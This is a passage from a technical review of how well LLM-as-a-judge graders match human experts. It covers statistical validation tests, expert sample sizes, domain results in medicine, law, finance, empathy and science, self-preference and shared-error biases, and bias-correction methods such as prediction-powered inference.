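3. Calculate the share of replies on which the judge model matched the others at least as well as the doctor did. Then calculate the share on which the doctor did at least as well as the judge model. Equal results count towards both shares.
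4. Subtract a cost parameter, ε, from the doctor's share, to reflect that doctors cost more money and effort than a judge model.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge model's share is significantly higher than the doctor's reduced share.
6. Repeat this for each doctor, and correct the results for having run several tests.
7. The judge model passes if it beats at least half of the doctors, which means two out of three.

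The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose, over 100 replies, the judge model matches the other doctors better on 15, the left-out doctor does so on 20, and they are equal on 65. The judge model then does at least as well as the doctor on 80% of replies, and the doctor does at least as well as the judge model on 85%. With ε at 0.1, the judge model's share must be significantly above 75%, and it isn't (p = 0.20). With ε at 0.2, it must be significantly above 65%, and it is (p = 0.007), even though the judge model did slightly worse than the doctor. Evaluators should therefore choose ε before they see any data and report it with the result.

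A small sample also makes the test hard to pass when ε is low. If the judge model and the doctor each did better on 18 replies, the p-value with ε at 0.1 would be about 0.05, which is too high to pass after the correction for several tests. A judge model exactly as good as the doctors would fail for lack of data.

Calderon and colleagues assume that the experts' collective answer is a fair substitute for the truth, so a judge model loses points if it flags a danger sign that all three doctors missed. The test is also too easy to pass when experts barely agree. If three experts graded 100 replies by tossing coins, a judge that did the same would usually pass with ε at 0.2, because it would agree with the experts as often as they agreed with each other. Measuring agreement between experts beforehand guards against this.

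A poor judge can also pass the test when failures are rare. If only two replies in 100 are bad, a judge that approves every reply can do worse than each doctor on at most a few replies, so it will pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and safety evaluations should use something similar.

In their own trials, nine of the ten datasets had at least one judge model that passed. They tried six models and four ways of prompting, so this doesn't mean that a typical judge model passes. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, all date from 2024 or earlier.

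### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test can't show that a judge model is as good as a person, because finding no difference may only mean that there were too few data. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is larger than some margin, and concludes that it is smaller only if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test to see whether a judge model can take a person's place in a group of graders without changing the group's agreement too much. The researchers measure agreement within the group by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders and with missing grades. They then replace each person in turn with the judge model and measure agreement again. The judge model passes if this changes agreement by less than the margin,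 which comes from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings, though it rated the films from a list without watching any, and failed on judging whether political statements were true. The people hardly agreed in either case, with an alpha of 0.20 for the films and 0.10 for the statements. Ordinary disagreement between people counts as acceptable in this test, so the standard is low when they agree on little.

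The failure on political statements is also hard to interpret. Alpha was 0.098 for people alone, 0.100 when the judge model replaced one person, and 0.090 when random labels did. These values differ by at most 0.010, well within the margin of 0.034. Replacing one person out of 43 barely changes the group's agreement, whatever the replacement, and He and colleagues show that the effect shrinks as the group grows. The judge model probably failed because the measurements were noisy.

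The method also has a statistical problem, because it recalculates alpha on hundreds of random resamples of the same grades and then treats the number of resamples as the sample size in the t-test. Drawing more resamples therefore tends to lower the p-value without adding any human labels, as the film results show.

Han and colleagues ask a similar question about a narrower task. Three expert annotators and 54 judge models compared 1,994 answers with a correct reference answer, and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge model first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models achieved this. The next step compares its kappa with the kappas between the experts, which averaged 0.801:

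z = (judge model's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas.

A judge model counts as human-like if z is between −1 and 1. Twenty-three models met this criterion, and another four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Han and colleagues put all 27 in their top tier.

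This test assumes that the variation among three experts shows how much variation is acceptable. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation rests on three numbers. If all three pairs happened to agree to almost the same degree, the standard deviation would be so small that a good judge model could fail. If one expert was careless, a poor judge model could pass. The results also depend on the cut-off, since 18 models would reach the top tier with a limit of 0.5 and 33 with a limit of 1.96. The high scores also depend on the judge models having a correct answer to compare with, which evaluators of open-ended advice can't always supply.

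### How many expert labels

Any figure from a sample of labels has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n outputs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table shows what the judge model's intervals in the 200-reply example would be if its results had come from 50, 200 or 1,000 expert-labelled replies. A fifth of the replies are bad in each case. The interval for kappa uses a longer formula.

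| Expert labels | Agreement (85%) | Kappa (0.48) | Bad replies caught (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75–95% | 0.17–0.80 | 19–81% |
| 200 | 80–90% | 0.33–0.64 | 35–65% |
| 1,000 | 83–87% | 0.41–0.55 | 43–57% |

Fifty labels are enough to reject a terrible judge model, but not to tell a mediocre one from a good one. The share of bad replies caught has the widest interval because it depends only on the bad replies, and a sample of 50 contains just ten. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many labels.

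Evaluators can calculate how many expert labels they need from the threshold they set for the judge model. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of bad replies, they need to test it on 29 bad replies and see it catch every one, since a judge model that catches only 90% would catch all 29 just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). Finding 29 bad replies takes about 145 labels if 20% of replies are bad, and about 1,450 if 2% are. Evaluators can get by with fewer labels if experts label extra replies that are likely to be bad, such as those from weak systems, but they then have to weight the results to match real use before reporting overall agreement or kappa.

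Published advice often recommends too few samples. He et al. give a minimum of 80 items, but their calculation uses 0.95 instead of 1.96, the z-score for 95% confidence. Correcting this raises the minimum to about 340. Chrome for Developers recommends adjusting the judge model on 30 to 50 expert-labelled samples, then running a final test on 15 to 20 new ones. If 10% of outputs are bad, a final test of 20 contains about two bad ones, and a judge model that catches only half of bad outputs has a one in four chance of catching both.

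The guide also suggests resampling the data ten times to check that good scores aren't luck. Resampling can show how uncertain a score is, though it usually takes hundreds of rounds. It can't make up for bad outputs missing from the sample.

Choosing which outputs to label can help somewhat. Unell and colleagues tested how well their selection method helps determine whether a judge model clears a preset threshold. It beat random selection in 65% of comparisons, down from 84% when the task was to estimate the judge model's score.

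### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises guidance on auditing judge models that Google published in October 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to check whether the judge model gives the same output the same score each time, compare it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and use several judges instead of one.

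Comparison with experts is the most important of these checks. Repeated scoring can reveal an ambiguous rubric, but Qwen 3 8B would have passed that check easily despite its strong position bias. Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate evaluator and running at least two different models on the same output. Agreement between the models is meant to help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review.

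Taking a majority vote among judge models improves accuracy only if the models make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would together be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but still only 80% if they all made the same errors. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

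Evaluators can use the expert labels they already have to check whether two judge models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model passes 20 of the 40 bad replies in the example. If their errors are independent, both will pass about ten of the same bad replies. If both pass 18 of the same ones, the second model adds very little.

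## Where judge models match experts and where they do not

Researchers have compared judge models with experts in medicine, law, finance, counselling and science, and have found anything from close agreement to almost none. Medicine has the most evidence. The best-known test in that field is HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark with the physician-written rubrics discussed earlier.

### HealthBench and its successor

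OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 specialties and seven themes such as emergency medicine and global health. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports that HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion.

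OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' verdicts and found that they agreed about as well as doctors agree with each other. The measure was macro F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. For either label,

F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave the label) / (times the judge gave it + times the expert gave it).

In the earlier example of 200 medical replies, the F1 is 2 × 150 / (170 + 160) = 0.91 for passes and 2 × 20 / (30 + 40) = 0.57 for fails, so macro F1 is 0.74. A judge that passes everything scores 0.89 on passes and 0 on fails, so its macro F1 is 0.44. When both graders pass the same share of items, Cohen's kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1. The shares are similar here, so the formula approximately gives the example's kappa of 0.48.

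Akyürek and colleagues report a macro F1 of about 0.80 between judge and expert and 0.81 between experts on their law and finance test, and note that both are higher than HealthBench's. The HealthBench doctors' agreement with each other was therefore below 0.81, or a kappa of about 0.6 at most, so GPT-4.1 matched the doctors on verdicts they often disagreed about themselves.

OpenAI's follow-up, which OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) summarises for clinicians, has 525 tasks of the kind that doctors bring to ChatGPT at work. OpenAI selected them from 15,079 candidates, and at least three physicians worked on each. The first wrote the conversation and the rubric, and another independently reviewed the task's realism and difficulty and the rubric's quality. A final adjudication resolved any remaining ambiguity and confirmed clinical accuracy. This process should catch contradictions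 like the one about abdominal pressure in the labour rubric, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4, the judge model, applies the rubrics as a doctor would.

HealthBench Professional also adjusts scores for length, because a model can gain rubric points simply by mentioning more things. It deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character reply loses 8.8 points. In OpenAI's tests, raising verbosity from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, so the adjustment removes nearly all of the gain. It penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length, but a 200-character warning loses only 0.6 points and will usually earn more than that if the rubric includes it.

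### A review of 134 healthcare studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies it compares on raw agreement, judge models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.2 sorting links between biomedical terms into four categories, and the highest from a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Judge models agreed with experts 89% of the time when checking 13,290 factual statements in hospital summaries, and 73% when rating mental-health counselling.

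These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they are only loosely comparable. In one reviewed study, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

The choice of expert standard can matter even more. One judge model matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions and split two to one on 60% of them. A judge that tosses a coin would match at least one expert on all of the split questions and half of the rest, or 80% overall, but would match the majority only 50% of the time. The 83% is therefore no evidence that the judge in the study wasn't guessing, though this example doesn't prove that it was.

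Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked original medical concepts, but 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered. An evaluator who validates a judge model only on unaltered examples may miss this weakness.

### Five clinical tasks

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in their tasks, experts, judge models and measures. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by running the same judge models on physician-graded work from several earlier studies. It counted a judge model's score as agreeing if it differed from the physicians' score by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales. The table shows the best of three leading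 models on each task.

| Work graded | Best judge model | Its agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency diagnoses | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Lists of diagnoses for difficult published cases | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

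The best judge model matched or beat the physicians' figure on three tasks and fell short on two. But an evaluator has to choose a judge before seeing these results, and a poorly chosen one can score much lower than the best. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%.

Much of that gap came from how harshly the models graded. Physicians gave these answers an average of 74% of the available points, as did Gemini, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Severity also changed with the task, so a fixed correction for each model wouldn't solve the problem. Claude was the harshest of the three models on the difficult published cases, with an average of 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency cases, with 82% against 78%.

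The comparison with physicians also slightly favours the judge models. Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with the physicians' reconciled or average score, but compared individual physicians with each other. A combined score is easier to match because it usually contains less random error than one physician's score. A judge model that agrees with the combined score as closely as physicians agree with each other may still be less accurate than a physician.

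### Law and finance

In the study of free-speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights, the judge models' scores for thoroughness correlated only weakly with the law students' average. But the students' own disagreement limits how high that correlation could go. If their agreement of 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the reliability of the average of three is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23.

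A judge that gave every step its true score would then correlate with the students' average at about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70% of that ceiling, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is about a third. This rough calculation uses only 22 cases, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 did much better than 0.33 implies.

The judge models also agreed with the students about which instructions worked best. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 minimal instructions, an expert's description of the legal test, or a description that the model had worked out from the Court's official guide. The students and all three judge models ranked the expert's version first and the minimal one last, for both thoroughness and conciseness. Judge models may be good enough to compare average results even when their scores for individual cases are unreliable.

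Under all three sets of instructions, the students thought GPT-5.4 was weakest at the hardest step, which is deciding whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. The judge models missed this under two of the sets, where they gave lower marks to an earlier step. In one case about photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, GPT-5.4 did not consider that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of paper for hidden messages, a practical point the Court accepted.

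PRBench tests narrower judgements. Its 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, each worded so that most readers would agree on whether a response meets it. One criterion deducts points if the response discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. For 101 tasks, two experts and three judge models marked every criterion for responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

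| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used a similar format for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, but its results were much less favourable to judge models. Two more experts in the same field re-marked 1,127 of the criteria, and agreement among the experts was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. The best of more than 40 judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of only 0.79.

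By the formula above, 0.79 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58, almost the same as the best judge models achieved on PRBench. The judge models therefore agreed with experts about equally well on both tests. They matched the level of agreement between experts on PRBench but fell far short of it on ProfBench, because the ProfBench experts agreed with each other much more than the PRBench experts did.

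### Empathy

Expert agreement also varies within a single subject. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers, judge models and three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The 21 dimensions they rated, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or made the other person feel understood, came from four questionnaires, some existing and some new.

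The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the dimensions, with a median of 0.60. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58.

Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the dimensions where the experts agreed with each other. The correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowd workers. Experts agreed well about practical advice (0.77) and attempts to explore the other person's experiences (0.76), both of which can be seen in the reply, for example as a suggestion or a question. They agreed poorly about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

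Before testing any judge model, an evaluator can have two or three experts rate a small sample. If they disagree about one dimension, a judge model will probably do badly on it as well. Kumar and colleagues point out that graders can't tell a speaker's intentions from a transcript, so a question about what the supporter wrote should produce better agreement among all graders.

### Scientific laws

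Judge models did unusually well in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asks AI systems to find equations that describe scientific data. GPT-5.4-mini checks whether a proposed equation respects known scientific constraints. In a nuclear-physics task, the best-fitting formula failed this check because it contained a peak that doesn't exist in nature. In a second part of the test, the same model compares a proposed equation with a hidden correct one. GPT-4.1 decides whether a model has reproduced a published formula from memory.

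Five experts labelled 135 items for each of three grading tasks. Kappa between the judge model and the experts' majority label was 0.82 for scientific validity, 0.84 for the match with the hidden equation and 0.77 for memorisation. All three values were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so general ability probably doesn't explain its success. Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed rubric based on the scientific literature and let it run code to test how each equation behaved. For the hidden equations, it also had the correct answer. The experts and engineers who prepared the tasks had already done most of the difficult scientific work.

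### Checking items and weighing quality

One explanation is that judge models are good at checking whether a stated item is present but bad at weighing overall quality. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Judge models did better on factual statements in hospital summaries than on counselling, and better on visible advice than on communicated understanding. They were close to chance at ranking research proposals in TASTE, and GDPval's judge model did worse than experts at choosing between finished pieces of work. The human-rights study adds little evidence because nearly every step the judges had to look for was present.

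Other results don't fit this pattern. In ProfBench, graders decide only whether a response meets a stated criterion. The experts hardly ever disagreed, yet the judge models made many mistakes. Their performance varied more by subject than by type of criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 0.87 in physics and 0.70 in chemistry, compared with 0.81 on criteria about extracting information and 0.77 on those about reasoning. The lowest agreement in the healthcare review also came from a task that used four fixed categories and required no judgment of overall quality.

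Judge models did well on some quality ratings. The best judge model agreed with physicians on consultation notes more often than physicians agreed with each other. The comparison with the hidden equation used a five-level scale, but each level had a definition. A score of 0.5 meant that the system had found the published part of the equation, and 0.75 meant that it had also found most of the new terms.

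A judge model does well when the rubric, the reference solution and the output together contain what it needs to reach a verdict. This explains its performance better than the distinction between presence checks and quality ratings does. That distinction often predicts performance too, because many presence checks meet the condition and many quality ratings don't. But a chemistry criterion that looks like a presence check may require the judge to recognise that two descriptions of a reaction are equivalent, while a quality scale with precise levels may require only a careful comparison.

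Even with this explanation, we can't predict how well a particular model will grade. When Gemini and Claude graded the same answers with the same 19-point rubric, one agreed with physicians more than twice as often as the other.

### Self-preference

A judge model can favor models from its own developer, a problem known as self-preference. OpenAI suspected this in GDPval's judge model. HealthBench raises the same concern, because an OpenAI judge gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 0.60, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 at 0.52.

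Wang and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing each judge's verdicts with the experts' on answers from three models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the judge marked criteria as met than the experts did. The last column is the difference between the most and least favoured models.

| Judge model | o3's answers | DeepSeek R1's answers | Grok 4's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
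| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| o3 | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 was too lenient with all three models by about the same amount, so its leniency would hardly change their ranking. Of the three judges that graded their own answers, only o3 favoured itself, and by only about two points. The largest bias was GPT-4.1 nano's against o3, a model from its own developer, which it marked far more harshly than the other two models. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's bias towards each system instead of assuming that it will favour itself or models from the same developer.

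More recent results also show little sign of strong self-preference. Buckley and colleagues looked for it in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of their five clinical tasks and found no systematic effect. In the human-rights study, GPT-5.5 graded GPT-5.4's reasoning, and its average scores were within 0.01 points of the students' on a five-point scale.

HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 to grade GPT-5.4, so it needs the same scrutiny. On writing and documentation tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 64.1 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 34.6 in its basic version, while physicians scored 32.1. A general preference for GPT-5.4's writing could have raised both of the model's scores, but it can't explain the gap of about 30 points between them.

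These measurements don't rule out self-preference elsewhere, and a bias of two points is enough to reverse the order of two close systems.

### Shared errors

The second problem is that the judge and the judged model may make the same mistake. Li and colleagues warn that models from one family often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge, so a judge can approve an error because it would have made the same one. It would still do so if it had no information about who wrote the answer and no bias towards its style.

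Suppose a system gives a wrong drug dose in 100 replies, and a judge model normally misses 20% of such errors. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, it passes 20 of the bad replies. If the judge makes the same mistake about the dose as the system in 60 of the cases, it passes those 60 and 20% of the other 40, or 68 in total. This problem would not show up in the judge's accuracy on other systems' answers.

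Removing the names of the systems or rewriting their answers in a neutral style can reduce self-preference, but neither helps when the judge and the system it grades make the same error. Giving the judge a correct reference solution does help, as it did in the finance test by Krumdick and colleagues, because the judge no longer has to rely on its own solution.

Judges from other developers can share errors too, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. The human-rights study is tentative evidence of this, because its three judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek yet agreed with each other more than with the students.

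### What a panel of judges can cure

Evaluators often respond to these problems with a panel of judge models from different developers. If one of three judges adds three points to its own family's score and the other two are neutral, the average rises by one point. Averaging also cancels differences in severity that go in opposite directions. On conciseness in the human-rights study, Claude graded 0.54 points lower than the students did, DeepSeek 0.44 higher and GPT-5.5 0.01 higher. The three models' average was 0.03 points below the students'.

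Averaging judges' scores can't remove an error that they all make in the same direction. On the difficult published cases in Buckley and colleagues' study, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude gave average scores of 80%, 77% and 71%, while the physicians gave 88%. The three models' average is 76%, which is 12 points too low. A panel can also be less accurate than its best judge. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini's average of 74% was right, but including GPT-5 and Claude lowers the average to about 63%.

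The agreement figures show the same effect. The panel agreed with physicians on 83% of the published cases, compared with 87% for GPT-5 alone. Under the 19-point rubric, it agreed with them on 44% of the answers, compared with 68% for Gemini alone. Li and colleagues note that panels were among the best performers in their review, including one that agreed with experts on 90% of items about lung-cancer care. But those panels worked on different tasks from the single judges, and their tasks had clear criteria, which may explain their success.

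Some evaluators may want to exclude any judge that shares a developer with the system under test. This removes direct self-preference but means that different panels grade different systems. Suppose two systems, one from OpenAI and one from Google, are equally good, and the judges are as severe as they were on the 19-point rubric. Gemini and Claude would give the OpenAI system an average of 65.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude would give the Google system 58%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points would come entirely from the choice of judges. It is safer to use the same panel for every system and to check each judge's bias with expert labels.

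In the clinical study, a small number of expert labels helped more than additional judges did. Buckley and colleagues took Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own hardware, and trained it further on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. This fine-tuning raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. The fine-tuned model beat the panel on two tasks, by 92% to 83% on the published cases and 61% to 44% on the 19-point rubric, and matched it on the other three.

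Neither putting five scored examples in the prompt nor using software to rewrite it automatically brought a consistent improvement. After fine-tuning, raw agreement on the emergency cases rose, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. A fine-tuned judge also reproduces the habits of the physicians who supplied the scores, so it will be too lenient if they were.

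## Combining a small expert sample with many model grades

A judge model that grades too generously or too harshly can still save expert time if experts grade a random subset of the same outputs. Evaluators can measure how the judge's grades differ from the experts' on that subset, then use the difference to correct the judge's grades on everything else. Suppose a judge model grades 10,000 replies from a medical chatbot and doctors grade 200 of them. As in the earlier table, the doctors pass 80% of the 200 and the judge passes 85% of the same 200.

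Without a correction, the judge's grades can put systems in the wrong order. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) consider a judge that marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers. If every system is right wherever the judge is right, the systems differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so it ranks the systems in reverse order. Real cases are less extreme. On a multiple-choice exam, marking against Llama 3 70B's answers put ten leading models from 2024 badly out of order, although 79% of its answers were right.

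### Correcting a pass rate from the judge's error rates

The older of two common corrections uses the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 150/160 = 0.9375. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 20/40 = 0.5. The judge passes most of the good replies and some of the bad ones, so

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

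Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. In the example, the formula corrects a judged rate of 85% to (0.85 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4375 = 80%, and a judged rate of 88% to about 87%.

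The judge's bias therefore depends on how good the system is. The judge would pass 72% of replies from a system whose true pass rate is 50%, and 92% from a system whose true pass rate is 95%. Subtracting five points from every system's score would give the wrong rate for both.

The denominator, 0.4375, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by it stretches every difference in judged rates, so one judged point is worth about 2.3 true points. It stretches the errors too. If experts have labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad replies, and the judge alone has graded N others, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate θ as

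[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the judged rate. Even with unlimited judge grades, which remove the first term, the 95% interval in the example is 80% ± 9.9 points. The 200 expert labels alone give 80% ± 5.5 points, so an evaluator who used this correction would have been better off ignoring the judge.

The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores what they show directly about the pass rate. It can still beat the labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when the true pass rate is 50%, and 89% when it is 80%. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough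 on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot replies.

The correction is more attractive when an evaluator has labels for one system and wants to score another without paying for new ones. Suppose the judge passes 88% of a second chatbot's replies. If the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots, the second is better by 3 / 0.4375 = 6.9 points. With plenty of judge grades, the margin of error on that difference is only about 2.5 points, because a mistake in the estimated error rates shifts both scores in the same direction.

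### When error rates differ between systems

That saving depends on the judge having the same error rates for both chatbots. Suppose 80% of each chatbot's replies deserve to pass, but the second's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge catches only 30% of its bad replies, compared with 50% of the first's. The judge then passes 85% of the first chatbot's replies and 89% of the second's, giving the second a false lead of four points. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot gives 80% and 89.1%, which widens the false lead to about nine points.

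Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with error rates shared across both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

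Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the difference between them could be zero. This requires labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing error rates. The shared correction can still be wrong when the systems pass this check. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

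Two other methods also start from the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate, and one version lets them vary between groups of outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them in a hypothesis test with error control that holds for small samples, which suits an evaluator who only needs to know whether a system meets a standard.

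### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction doesn't need error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average over the large set and add the average difference between expert and judge on the labelled subset:

estimate = judge's average + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade).

Suppose the judge passes 84% of the chatbot's other 9,800 replies. On the 200 labelled replies, the experts' pass rate is five percentage points below the judge's, so the estimate is 84 − 5 = 79%. The same formula works for scores on a scale.

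The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, so a poor judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. The labelled outputs do need to be a random sample of the outputs being scored. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data, so evaluators who have used the 200 labels to adjust the judge's prompt need new labels for the correction.

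With n labelled outputs and N graded only by the judge, the variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(expert − judge)/n.

The first term becomes negligible as the number of judge grades grows. The second depends on how much the judge's errors vary, so a judge that is always half a point too low adds nothing to it. In the example, the judge is one point too high on 10% of replies, one point too low on 5% and right on the rest, so its errors have a variance of 0.1475. The variance of the experts' own grades is 0.16, so the gain is small. With a slightly worse judge, the method would have given a less precise estimate than the expert grades alone.

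A tuned version removes that risk. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the labelled ones).

With λ at 1 this is the original method, and with λ at 0 it leaves out the judge's grades. The best λ is the covariance between expert and judge grades divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's grades. Here that is about 0.54, so the estimate becomes 80 + 0.54 × (84 − 85) = 79.5%. The judge gave slightly higher grades to the labelled replies than to the rest, which suggests that the doctors by chance graded a slightly better batch, and the formula adjusts for about half of that difference.

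At the best λ, the variance is

(Var(expert)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between judge and expert. In the example ρ is 0.49 and ρ² is 0.24. With unlimited judge grades, 200 expert labels therefore do the work of 200 / (1 − 0.24), or about 263. With only 2,000 judge grades they already do the work of 256, so further grades add almost nothing.

| Method, with 200 expert labels and unlimited judge grades | 95% margin of error |
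|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ± 9.9 points |
| Expert labels alone | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.3 points |
| Tuned version | ± 4.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. Intervals from the tuned method were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction. In three of the six cases, intervals from the raw judge grades never contained the true win rate.

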